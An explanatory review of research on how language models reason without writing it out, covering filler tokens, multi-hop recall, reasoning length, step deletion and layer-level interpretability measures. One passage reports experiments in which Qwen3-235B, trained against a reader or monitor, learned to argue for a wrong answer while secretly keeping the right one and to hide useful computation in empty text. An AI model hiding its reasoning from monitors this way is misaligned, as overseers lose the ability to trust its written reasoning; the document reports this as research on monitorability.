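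Filler is a clear example of computation that a reader can't recover from the text, because the same sequence follows every question and contains no information about any particular problem. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5 examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It wrote its own filler in 71 percent of attempts, and in those attempts a sequence of 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7 to 45.8 percent.

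The gain in accuracy doesn't show where the extra work takes place, or even that it takes place at the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues found that filler placed before the question didn't help on their tasks. This would make sense if the model works on the question at the filler positions, because those positions can't draw on later text. But when Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from drawing on any earlier text, the benefit remained in one setting, multiplication without examples. The model can't have been working on the question at the filler positions in that case. Perhaps the filler changed how it distributed its attention. Both groups had to examine the internals of open models to learn more, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

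Filler also helps much less than written reasoning does. On Greenblatt's competition problems, filler added about 6 points, while written reasoning added 45.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Questions that chain facts together are better suited than arithmetic problems to counting the steps a model takes one after another, because a model can work out several parts of an arithmetic expression at once. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Tesla died, for example, a model has to recall that he died at 86 before it can recall that element 86 is radon.

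A correct answer is evidence that a model reasoned in two steps only if it had no shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because her name and the country often appear together. They therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in the training data.

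Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided shortcuts by inventing facts and fine-tuning models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one. These successes are strong evidence of hidden reasoning, because the models can't have memorised the combination. The failures are harder to interpret, but a shortage of layers doesn't explain why the models succeed on only one kind of question, since both kinds need two steps and the models have the same layers for each.

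Greenblatt returned to natural facts in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), using question templates with so many possible answers that always guessing the most common one would score below 5 percent. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7 percent of two-step questions and 3.9 percent of three-step ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46 and 18 percent, and adding filler raised these scores to 60 and 34 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off, so Greenblatt counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. He acknowledged a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text.

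Four steps is not a general limit, though. Greenblatt also printed lookup tables in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 could match entries instead of recalling facts. With the problem and tables repeated, it made two and three lookups in a row without error and got more than 75 percent of the four-step questions right. On natural facts, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered 31 percent of two-step questions. How hard each fact is to recall apparently matters as much as the number of steps.

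Accuracy also drops when a lookup depends on the result of an earlier step. With repeats, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time when asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death, which it can look up at the same time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such facts, it was right 7.3 percent of the time. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but the difference is hardly enough to explain so large a drop.

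Researchers have more control if they generate tasks that need exactly k dependent steps. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) uses two such tasks. In the first, a liar chain, the model has to decide whether the last person tells the truth. For example, the model might read that Omar is honest, that Bert vouches for Omar, and that Ben calls Bert a liar. In the second, five people swap objects in pairs and the model has to say who ends up with a given object, much as in the cup problem. Each item also contains k irrelevant steps.

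Gan and colleagues used two models that choose among listed options and write nothing. Qwen3.5-4B is an ordinary transformer with about 4 billion parameters. SanSi is a looped transformer with 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and it can loop up to eight times before it answers. Gan and colleagues trained both on chains of up to 8 steps and tested them on up to 16. They say a model "holds" a depth if it gets at least 75 percent right at that depth and every smaller one.

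Qwen3.5-4B handled up to 3 steps on both tasks, although in theory 48 layers might be enough for trillions of swaps. SanSi handled liar chains of up to 3 steps after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, which is beyond anything in its training. On swaps, it handled 2 after one loop and 9 after eight. With chains of 9 to 16 steps, Qwen3.5-4B was right exactly half the time, the same as guessing, while SanSi was right 72.6 percent of the time after eight loops.

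These results favour the view that when a chain of dependent steps is long enough, the model has to write it out. If an ordinary model solves a 12-step liar chain when it writes out the steps, but does no better than chance when it answers immediately, it must be using what it wrote.

The number of layers needed per step seems to depend on both the task and the training. On liar chains, one loop (24 layer runs) handles 3 steps, two loops (48) handle 6, and four loops (96) handle 11, or about eight layer runs per step. On swaps, the figure is 12 after one loop and 21 after eight. When Gan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B four times as long, it held 5 steps on liar chains with the same layers as before. The 75 percent threshold is also more lenient for liar chains, where guessing scores 50 percent, than for swaps, where it scores 20 percent.

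Even a constant ratio of layers to steps wouldn't show that the first eight layers do the first step and the next eight do the second. The model could do several steps together in the middle layers, use the rest to prepare the input and the output, and still complete the same number of steps and give the same answers.

### Whether longer reasoning means a harder problem

If models wrote more on harder problems, a reader could use length to judge how much computation a problem needed. De Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote on each problem with how long people spent on it, in seven kinds of task including arithmetic, syllogisms and visual puzzles. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average correlation within a task as 0.57 and the correlation between task averages as 0.97. The correlations within tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89,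 according to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025).

The figure of 0.97 is based on only seven points, one per task, so it is less impressive than it looks. A correlation of 0.57 means that human times account for about a third of the variation in length between problems of the same kind. The rest could come from differences between people and models, from chance, or from stylistic habits.

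Critics questioned the interpretation more than the data. Hu (2026) argued that the tokens may help the model produce its next words without representing the computation behind them. Vankov and colleagues (2026) varied GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning-effort setting and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also found that the model reasoned at length about 2 + 2. Dujmović (2026) objected that two systems can behave alike but work quite differently, as a bird and a car do. De Varda and colleagues replied that the regularity is real and that they weren't claiming a shared mechanism.

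Hu and Wang then found that the effort setting didn't change the match with human times. This is weak evidence, because the setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and had modest effects elsewhere. Their comparison of easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums without and with carrying, is more persuasive. The harder version produced more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down when the numbers were written as digits but not reliably when they were written as words, and the larger model's token counts followed the same pattern, which verbosity alone would not explain.

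In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) tried to rule out the possibility that models write more out of habit when a problem's form makes it look hard. The study used 160 small puzzles about everyday events, which 120 people solved. In one, Alec is working at a renaissance fair, and people end up having to make something seem like part of the act. The possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that his phone rang during a performance. The puzzle's form doesn't show how hard it is.

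After allowing for the length of the text, Arthur found correlations with human times from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS-120B. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.33. DeepSeek V3, which has no special training in reasoning and which Arthur told to think step by step, had 0.20. The difference between the two DeepSeek models was too small to rule out chance. Some relation between length and difficulty remains, but it is looser than the original averages suggest. Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to study the same question, and in *Performative Thinking?* they describe the correlation as brittle.

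The length of the reasoning also depends on whether the model is making progress. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data from de Varda and colleagues, separating successes from failures. On the visual puzzles, the reasoning before wrong answers was about twice as long as the reasoning before right ones, partly because hard puzzles take longer and models get them wrong more often. But the reasoning behind failures was still longer when Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, whereas people spent longer on the attempts they got right. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so this comparison is between different models, and on a relational reasoning task the result depended on how Wang set up the analysis. Still, a reader who sees an unusually long chain-of-thought can't tell whether the problem required it or the model was stuck.

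None of this is evidence about how models use their layers. The length of the written reasoning is a fair guide to total computation, but not to how much of a model's depth is used. Hu and Wang call token count a coarse proxy and suggest that measuring computation per token might work better.

### Deleting steps

A chain-of-thought can be the right length and still contain steps that the answer doesn't depend on. To find these steps, researchers delete parts of the chain and see whether the answer changes. *Time-for-Accuracy* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a measure called effective logical depth on this test. The measure borrows from Charles Bennett's idea of logical depth, which separates how long it takes to describe something from how long it takes to work it out. For example, the millionth digit of pi is easy to describe but takes a lot of computation to find. Effective logical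 depth similarly counts only the written steps that the answer needs.

On sums where each step adds the next number to a running total, accuracy stayed flat until the model was allowed about as many written steps as the problem required, then rose. This pattern is expected if the model does the computation in its written steps. Deleting parts of the written reasoning lowered accuracy in only a few places, mostly near the start of the longer problems.

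With school mathematics problems, the model stayed nearly perfect without the opening steps when it only had to read the answer off the remaining text. It did much worse when it had to solve the problem again from the shortened text. In the tennis-ball problem, deleting "2 cans of 3 make 6" leaves "5 + 6 = 11", which still contains the answer, even though the model needed the deleted step to write that line. Deleting steps from finished reasoning can therefore make them look less important than they were while the model was writing.

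This complicates a result that Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in July, in which removing half the steps from a model's reasoning barely affected its performance. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, concluded that the steps may have no link to the final output. But the remaining steps may instead have repeated the deleted content, or the model may have recomputed it in its layers, as it can for a product like 2 × 3 without writing anything. Deletion alone can't distinguish these three explanations, because each would leave the answer unchanged.

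Inserting snippets of text into models' reasoning gives more direct evidence that models use what they write. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* and found that the insertions reliably changed the models' outputs, though the models didn't acknowledge the influence. If the answer had been fixed in advance and the written reasoning were only for show, the insertions should have made no difference.

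On the visual puzzles, Wang found more words such as "wait" and "actually" in failed attempts than in successful ones, about 0.4 extra per 1,000 characters after allowing for length, model and puzzle. On the relational task, failed attempts instead contained more repeated phrases. We can't tell from these counts whether such words cause failures or just appear when a model is already going wrong. Testing that would require blocking the words.

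Blocking words such as "wait" could also remove something the model uses. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with a reward for answering correctly while misleading a second model that read its reasoning. The trained model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong answer. It used the cue word to return to its first answer, while the second model followed the argument.

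In another run, the same model received two questions at once, and a monitor penalised anything in its reasoning about the first question that was relevant to the second. The model eventually wrote empty text in the first part and answered the second question correctly 96.5 percent of the time. Removing the empty text lowered accuracy to 94.4 percent, and replacing it with a single random token restored accuracy completely. The deletion test alone would have made the text look like slightly useful reasoning, but the model only needed a token in that position.

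## How researchers measure which layers matter

An accuracy score can show that a model completed several steps without writing them down, but not which layers performed them. To identify those layers, researchers use models whose internal vectors they can record and change. They calculate some measurements, called readouts, from the vectors of an ordinary run. A readout can show that a layer changed the residual stream a lot, or that the answer could already be decoded halfway through the layers. Testing whether the model needed a part of the computation requires an intervention, in which researchers remove or replace that part and see what changes.

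### An invented six-layer model

Suppose a model with six layers is completing "2 cans of 3 make", and the next token can only be "3" or "6". Its residual stream has three numbers. The first is a mark for "the product is 6", which later layers can read but the output matrix does not use. The second and third are the scores for "3" and "6". The stream starts at (0, 4, 0), which favours repeating "3".

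| Layer | Adds | Stream afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (2, −1, 0) | (3, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 0) |
| 5 | (1, 0, 3) | (6, 2, 3) |
| 6 | (0, 0, 3) | (6, 2, 6) |

The final scores are 2 for "3" and 6 for "6", so "6" has a probability of 98 percent. The example leaves out normalisation, but otherwise the measurements work as they do in a real model.

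### The size and direction of what a layer adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compare each layer's addition with the stream it is added to. One of their measures concerns size:

relative contribution = length of the addition ÷ length of the stream before the layer

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Layer 2 of the invented model adds a vector of length 2.24 to a stream of length 3.16, so its relative contribution is 2.24 / 3.16 = 0.71. Layer 4's relative contribution is 0.22.

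A high value means that the layer changed the stream a lot, but the change may not have mattered, since a later layer may cancel it. Even a small addition can matter if it changes which of two tokens the model favours. Later layers also tend to score lower because the stream grows as layers add to it. An addition of length 5 is half as long as a stream of length 10, but only a twentieth as long as a stream of length 100. A model could learn larger weights in its later layers to compensate, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training discourages large weights. The decline is more than an artefact, because each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before reading it, so a relatively small addition changes less of what the next layer reads.

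The other measure concerns direction:

cosine = (addition · stream) ÷ (length of the addition × length of the stream)

The dot stands for multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The cosine lies between −1 and 1. Csordás and colleagues take a negative value to mean that the layer is erasing features, a value near zero that it is adding new ones, and a positive value that it is strengthening features already present. Layer 1 of the invented model lowers the score for "3", which is all the stream contains at that point, and its cosine is −0.71. Layer 3 adds to a mark already in the stream, and its cosine is 0.83.

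This interpretation assumes that each feature has its own direction. Many researchers think that models store more features than the stream has dimensions, so the directions overlap, and strengthening one feature can look like erasing another. A layer can also add something new and still have a positive cosine. Layer 5 is the first to raise the score for "6", and most of what it adds is new, but its cosine is 0.29 because it also adds a little to the mark.

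Some researchers use a different cosine, between the stream before a layer and the stream after it. If this value is close to 1, the layer has barely changed the stream's direction, so they treat the layer as irrelevant. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that this cosine poorly predicts the damage from removing a layer. In the open model OLMo, layer 16 looked almost irrelevant by this measure, but removing it could seriously disrupt the model's predictions.

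### The logit lens

The logit lens shows what a model would predict if it stopped after a given layer. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to the vector h at that layer:

lens prediction = softmax(W · norm(h))

Softmax is the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities. After layer 4 of the invented model, the scores are 2 for "3" and 0 for "6", so the lens gives "6" a probability of 12 percent. After layer 5, it gives "6" a probability of 73 percent.

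Researchers usually compare the lens prediction with the final one in two ways. The KL divergence adds up p × ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is a token's final probability and q is its probability under the lens. It is zero when the two predictions are identical. In the invented model, it is 2.00 after layer 4 and 0.24 after layer 5. The top-five overlap is the share of the five most likely tokens that the two predictions have in common. A low divergence or a high overlap means the final prediction can already largely be read from that layer.

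The stream can contain an answer that the lens doesn't show. After layer 4, the stream contains a strong mark for 6, but the lens ranks "3" higher because the mark doesn't affect the scores that the output matrix produces. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that information later layers rely on may never appear as a top token, and that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be overwritten later.

The middle layers of real models also may not encode information the way the output layer does. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens over others. They measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits in most layers, whereas the final predictions of a small and a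 large model from another family differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A few entries in the stream also vary far more than the rest, and these can distort the lens and dominate a cosine.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, gives each layer a translator, consisting of a matrix A and a constant vector b:

tuned lens prediction = softmax(W · norm(A · h + b))

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators to match the model's final prediction, and the resulting tuned lens was less biased and more accurate than the logit lens. In the invented model, the translators for layers 1 to 4 could add the mark to the score for "6". The tuned lens would then give "6" a probability of 73 percent after layer 2, so the answer would be readable three layers earlier without any change to the model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes a real case in which a model completed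 a passage that begins with "best of times". The logit lens showed the step from "best" to "worst" only at layers 9 to 11, but the tuned lens showed it from layer 3.

The earlier reading isn't necessarily better, because a translator trained to match the final answer can predict it before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a prompt where the model had to reach "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way up the model and crowded out "Mars". In roughly the bottom third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

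Gurnee and colleagues propose a third lens, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the remaining layers with the average effect that a small change at the middle layer has on the final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. Through most of the network, this lens was the worst of the three at predicting the output. But on multi-step questions, removing the direction it assigned to the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the directions the other lenses assigned. So the lens that best predicts the output isn't the one that best identifies the intermediate concepts the model uses to produce it.

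The choice of lens depends on what a researcher wants to know. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, chose the logit lens to measure how close the stream was to a state from which the answer could be read directly. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) uses the tuned lens because middle layers may encode information differently.

### Skipping a layer

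The logit lens is equivalent to removing all the remaining layers at once, so it can't show what any one of them contributes. Layer skipping tests them separately. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally and record every layer's addition. They then run it again with layer s skipped, so that the stream passes it unchanged, and measure the effect on each later layer l:

effect of s on l = length of the change in l's addition ÷ length of l's original addition

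Researchers also record how much the output probabilities change. If the effect on a later layer is large, that layer depends on what layer s did, either directly or through the layers between them.

To try this on the invented model, suppose layer 5 always raises the score for "6" by the mark minus 2, and every other layer adds the same thing regardless of its input. Skipping layer 2 means the mark is 3 instead of 5 when it reaches layer 5, so layer 5 raises the score by 1 instead of 3. The effect of layer 2 on layer 5 is 2 ÷ 3.16, or 0.63, and the final probability of "6" falls from 98 to 73 percent. Skipping layer 6 also lowers the probability to 73 percent, but it doesn't change what any other layer adds. A layer can therefore strongly affect the next token without any later layer depending on its output.

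Another version measures a layer's effect on later tokens. Csordás and colleagues skip the layer up to a chosen position in the text and measure changes only after that position. A large change means that the model used the layer's output again. Only the few layers above a late layer can use its results at later tokens, so the measured effect would decline somewhat towards the top however well a model used its depth.

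Skipping can also exaggerate a layer's importance. It replaces the layer's addition with zeros, but later layers may depend on that addition having a certain average value, in which case they receive a vector unlike any in training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that such an intervention can produce internal states that no input could produce. The output may then change because of the unusual state rather than the loss of the layer's useful work.

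Removing a component can also understate its importance, because later components sometimes adjust and partly make up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) says that every compensating component found so far is in a late layer. Some of this compensation is a side effect of normalisation, which rescales what remains of the stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* estimates that normalisation explains at most about 30 percent of the compensation on average.

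The results also depend on how researchers measure damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed components from models that combine attention with other mechanisms. In a Qwen model, how much a removal changed next-token predictions on a sample of Wikipedia text had almost no correlation (−0.07) with how much it lowered accuracy on two question-answering benchmarks.

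### Why maxima rise with length

Skipping a layer has a separate effect at every position in the text, and researchers have to combine these effects into one number. Csordás and colleagues take the maximum over positions and prompts, because a model may use some late layers only rarely, when a problem requires them, and an average could hide such cases.

Adding positions can raise the maximum effect but never lower it. If the effect at each position independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 0.5, the maximum would exceed 0.5 in about 10 percent of texts with 100 positions, 63 percent with 1,000, and nearly all with 10,000. Positions in a real text aren't independent, so the percentages would differ, but longer texts would still tend to have higher maxima. The formula also divides by the length of the later layer's original addition, so a position where that layer normally does almost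 nothing can produce a very large value.

This matters especially for agents, because their input grows with every turn. Cui and Luo take the same kind of maximum over that input, so it could rise even if the model processed each token in the same way throughout. Comparing equal numbers of positions, or using the median as well as the maximum, would help distinguish a change in processing from the effect of a longer input.

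### Erasing and patching a single vector

Residual erasure removes the information in the residual stream at one token and one layer. Csordás and colleagues replace the vector there with the layer's average vector over many problems, then record the largest change in the probabilities of the answer tokens. Repeating this at every layer shows the last layer at which the model still uses the information stored at that token. If erasing the "3" in "2 cans of 3" changes the answer at every layer up to layer 20 but not at any later layer, the model no longer uses that position after layer 20.

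The model may still be using the number, however, because attention could have copied the 3 to another token by then, and erasure wouldn't remove the copy. The average vector also carries some information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that substituting an average deletes only the information that varies between examples. If the examples are all school mathematics problems, the replacement still contains whatever those problems have in common.

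Causal patching follows one piece of information through the model. Curth and colleagues used short family stories that end just before the model has to name a relationship. They took stories in which all the relations were between siblings and changed a single word, such as "brother" to "father". They kept the cases where this changed the model's answer, for example from "brother" to "uncle". They then ran the changed story again, but replaced one vector, at one layer and one token, with the vector from the original story. The result is a recovery score:

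recovery = (D patched − D changed) ÷ (D original − D changed)

D is the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one. If D is 4 for the original story, −2 for the changed story and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, and recovery is 0.5. Curth and colleagues count negative results as zero.

High recovery at the changed word means either the information hasn't yet moved to later tokens or the final token still gets it directly from the changed word. High recovery at the final token means the information has already arrived there. If both are low, the information is spread over other tokens or still on its way.

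Patching inserts vectors from real runs instead of zeros or averages, although the resulting combination of vectors may still be unusual. It can follow only information that differs between the two stories. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying a vector from the original run into the changed run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the model needed the original vector. Patching also takes a lot of computation. Testing every position and layer for a 100-token story and a 40-layer model takes 4,000 runs for each changed word.

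### Why effective depth depends on the measurement

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turn the readouts into single numbers. They place effective depth at the layer where one of these happens:

- The cosine changes from negative to positive.
- The KL divergence falls below half its maximum.
- The top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3.

The invented model's results are as follows. The last column gives the final probability of "6" when the model skips that layer.

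| Layer | Relative contribution | Cosine | KL divergence | "6" if skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.71 | 2.90 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 2.00 | 73% |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 2.00 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 73% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 73% |

Effective depth is 3 by the cosine, which turns positive at layer 3, and 5 by the KL divergence, which first falls below half its maximum of 2.90 at layer 5. Both are correct, because from layer 3 onwards the layers no longer work against what the stream already contains, but the output matrix can't use the result until layer 5 has turned the mark into a score. Neither number shows which layers the model could do without, since skipping layer 5 or 6 does as much harm as skipping layer 2.

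Csordás and colleagues also use a depth score, which is the average of the layer numbers weighted by each layer's importance. If the weight is the fall in the probability of "6", the invented model scores 3.9. Layers 3 and 4 are closest to that average but matter least.

The measurements disagree in similar ways on real models. For the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B on school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues got an effective depth of 30 from the cosine, 40 from the KL divergence and 45 from the overlap. For Qwen3 in agent tasks, Cui and Luo got about 40 percent of the layers from the cosine and at least 92 percent from the lens. A claim that a model uses 65 percent of its depth means little without the name of the measurement.

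Effective depth also depends on the cut-off, which is largely arbitrary. If the cut-off for KL divergence were three quarters of the maximum instead of half, the invented model's effective depth would be 2 instead of 5. An average overlap of 0.3 means that the two predictions share, on average, 1.5 of their top five tokens, and the shared tokens may not include the one the model chooses. The cosine rule assumes that negative values are followed by positive ones, but Curth and colleagues found that this trend appeared to be reversed in a small model called Phi-1.

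In one 28-layer model, the KL rule gave an effective depth of 1 on school mathematics problems, 20 on an easier task and 24 on a harder one, while the overlap measure gave 23 or 24 on all three. The model is unlikely to have finished its work at layer 1 on just one of the three tasks. A brief dip in the curve, or an unusually high value at the bottom, could produce that result. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable, particularly the two based on the lens.

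The disagreement would remain even with more precise measurements. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) examines three other ways to rank layers: how sensitive the model's error is to a layer's weights, how much those weights change in fine-tuning, and how much the error grows when the layer is removed. It shows mathematically that these are different quantities, which coincide only under conditions that deep transformers don't meet.

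## Layer use when a model answers a single question

Language models with more layers tend to do better. Csordás and colleagues found this across 132 open models on a public leaderboard, even after allowing for width. The extra layers might let a model carry out a longer chain of steps before it writes a token, or they might just divide the same steps into smaller increments.

If models use more layers on harder questions, someone reading their written reasoning can't see some of the extra computation. Otherwise, models have to write more tokens to do more reasoning.

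### The change halfway up the network

Csordás and colleagues made most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 80 layers, using ten school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. They chose mathematics because earlier experiments had found that removing layers does little harm to a model's performance on most tasks, but more harm on mathematics. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for models building on intermediate results within their layers, if they do so.

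Several measurements changed near the middle of the network. In the first half, each layer's addition was fairly large relative to the residual stream. This relative size then fell sharply, especially for the attention steps, and grew again only in the last few layers. Most layers shortly before the middle opposed what the stream already contained, while most layers after it reinforced those contents. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the model's final prediction near the middle.

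Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on what the layers above it did, but it changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few at the very top.

So the late layers matter for the token the model is about to write but hardly affect later ones. A layer's position alone could explain a gradual decline in its effect on later tokens towards the top of the network, but not a sharp drop in the middle. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. They consider this wasteful, since only the few most likely tokens matter for most practical tasks.

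Ten problems are a small sample, but the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern. Csordás and colleagues reach the same conclusions in the conference version of the paper, which also covers the OLMo 2 models.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

Csordás and colleagues tested whether a model uses its late layers more for harder problems. They calculated the depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance, for competition problems from the MATH collection, which come with difficulty levels, and for questions from MQuAKE that chain together a known number of facts. With 20 random examples at each level, the score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

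They also erased the residual stream at individual tokens. On an arithmetic problem, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network, but not after that. If the model had worked through the calculation one step per group of layers, the numbers for the later steps should have mattered for longer. The result was less clear on a question that chained two facts, but there too the second half of the network showed no sign of useful computation on the question.

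These tests could have missed some adaptation. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it leaves out anything a late layer does for the token the model is about to produce. Llama's layers may also have contained few long chains of steps to find, given that GPT-4 rarely answered even two-step questions without written reasoning in Greenblatt's tests. If Llama couldn't solve the longer questions without written reasoning either, its layers wouldn't show the steps of a solution.

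The erasure test also assumes that models complete the steps in order, from lower layers to higher ones. Pan and colleagues describe supporting evidence from a study of GPT-2 and LLaMA, in which lower layers selected the relevant statements and higher layers carried out the reasoning. But *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models recall a chain of facts in order.

Another experiment compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48 layers. For every pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller model's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of the smaller model corresponded to roughly layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, some of its layers should have had no good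 counterpart in the smaller one.

This suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, and even the best-matching layers can match poorly. The larger model could follow the same overall course as the smaller one while doing additional computation.

### Models that use more of their depth

Qwen 3 32B was the exception among the models Csordás and colleagues examined. In an appendix, they write that it "uses all its layers". Up to around layer 40 of 64, its layers seemed to work independently, without building on one another's results from earlier tokens. One layer then brought in most of the information from the earlier text. Yet this model's depth score didn't rise with difficulty either, which suggests that a model can use all its layers without using them differently on harder questions.

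Small models trained from scratch did use more layers for the later steps of a calculation. Csordás and colleagues trained models with 244 million parameters on arithmetic, some of them ordinary transformers and others a design called MoEUT, which reuses the same layers. All of them showed the effect, but it was stronger in MoEUT, particularly when the model was trained to predict only the answer and not the question. The numbers in a question are unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them may use some layers to represent its uncertainty, leaving fewer for the calculation.

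MoEUT also did better on multiplication and division problems longer than those in its training when it didn't learn to predict the questions. Its accuracy rose from 36 to 63 percent, while that of ordinary transformers rose from 41 to 48 percent. The evidence about depth is weaker than the evidence about accuracy because it comes from inspecting four examples by hand.

Fine-tuning an existing model on the same kind of arithmetic made much less difference. It increased the maximum effect of Llama 3.2 3B's late layers on later tokens, but individual examples showed that the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer. The maximum therefore overstated how much more the model used its late layers.

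Depth use also depends on how developers add layers. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that start training with few layers and gain new ones in the middle of the network as training continues. At 1.7 billion parameters, these models had higher depth scores on MATH problems than models trained at full depth from the start, so underused late layers aren't inevitable in transformers.

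### Models trained to write long reasoning

Models that write long chains of thought do much better on hard problems, perhaps partly because they use more layers for each token. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing Qwen2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on long written reasoning from its R1 model. Each pair has the same architecture, so any difference in how the two models use their layers must come from the training.

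The tasks were HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage; GSM8K; and AIME24, a difficult competition for high-school students. The table gives effective depth as a percentage of all layers for the two larger model sizes.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, original | Cosine | 58 | 65 | 65 |
| 14B, long reasoning | Cosine | 56 | 65 | 65 |
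| 32B, original | Cosine | 69 | 73 | 73 |
| 32B, long reasoning | Cosine | 67 | 67 | 73 |
| 14B, original | KL divergence | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 14B, long reasoning | KL divergence | 85 | 83 | 88 |
| 32B, original | KL divergence | 95 | 91 | 94 |
| 32B, long reasoning | KL divergence | 92 | 88 | 91 |

The version trained on long reasoning doesn't have greater effective depth in any of these twelve comparisons. Hu and colleagues attribute its better reasoning to the longer text, not to deeper computation at each token. This is fairly good evidence about models that learned from another model's reasoning, but weaker evidence about models like R1 itself, which learned through trial and error and may have changed in other ways.

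The evidence on difficulty is weaker. Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays largely the same from the easiest task to the hardest. But when measured by the cosine, effective depth is three or four layers greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag for all four models in the table. When measured by the KL divergence, it is one or two layers greater on AIME24 for the 14B models and one layer smaller for the 32B models.

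The measures are too unstable to show whether differences this small are real. By the KL divergence, the 28-layer long-reasoning model had an effective depth of 1 on school mathematics, while the original version of that model had 22. The cosine measure produced a less extreme outlier: a 7B model had an effective depth of 16 on both HellaSwag and AIME24 but 11 on GSM8K, which lies between them in difficulty. Since the cosine measure can move five layers for no apparent reason, it can rule out a large shift with difficulty, but not a shift of three or four layers.

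### Puzzles with a known number of steps

Curth and colleagues looked for smaller shifts with a more controlled task. They used family stories whose difficulty depends on how many relations the model has to combine. In a two-step story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the text ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". The model has to produce "daughter" as the next token. There were 100 stories for each number of steps from 2 to 10. Every answer was a single token, so the model couldn't write out intermediate steps.

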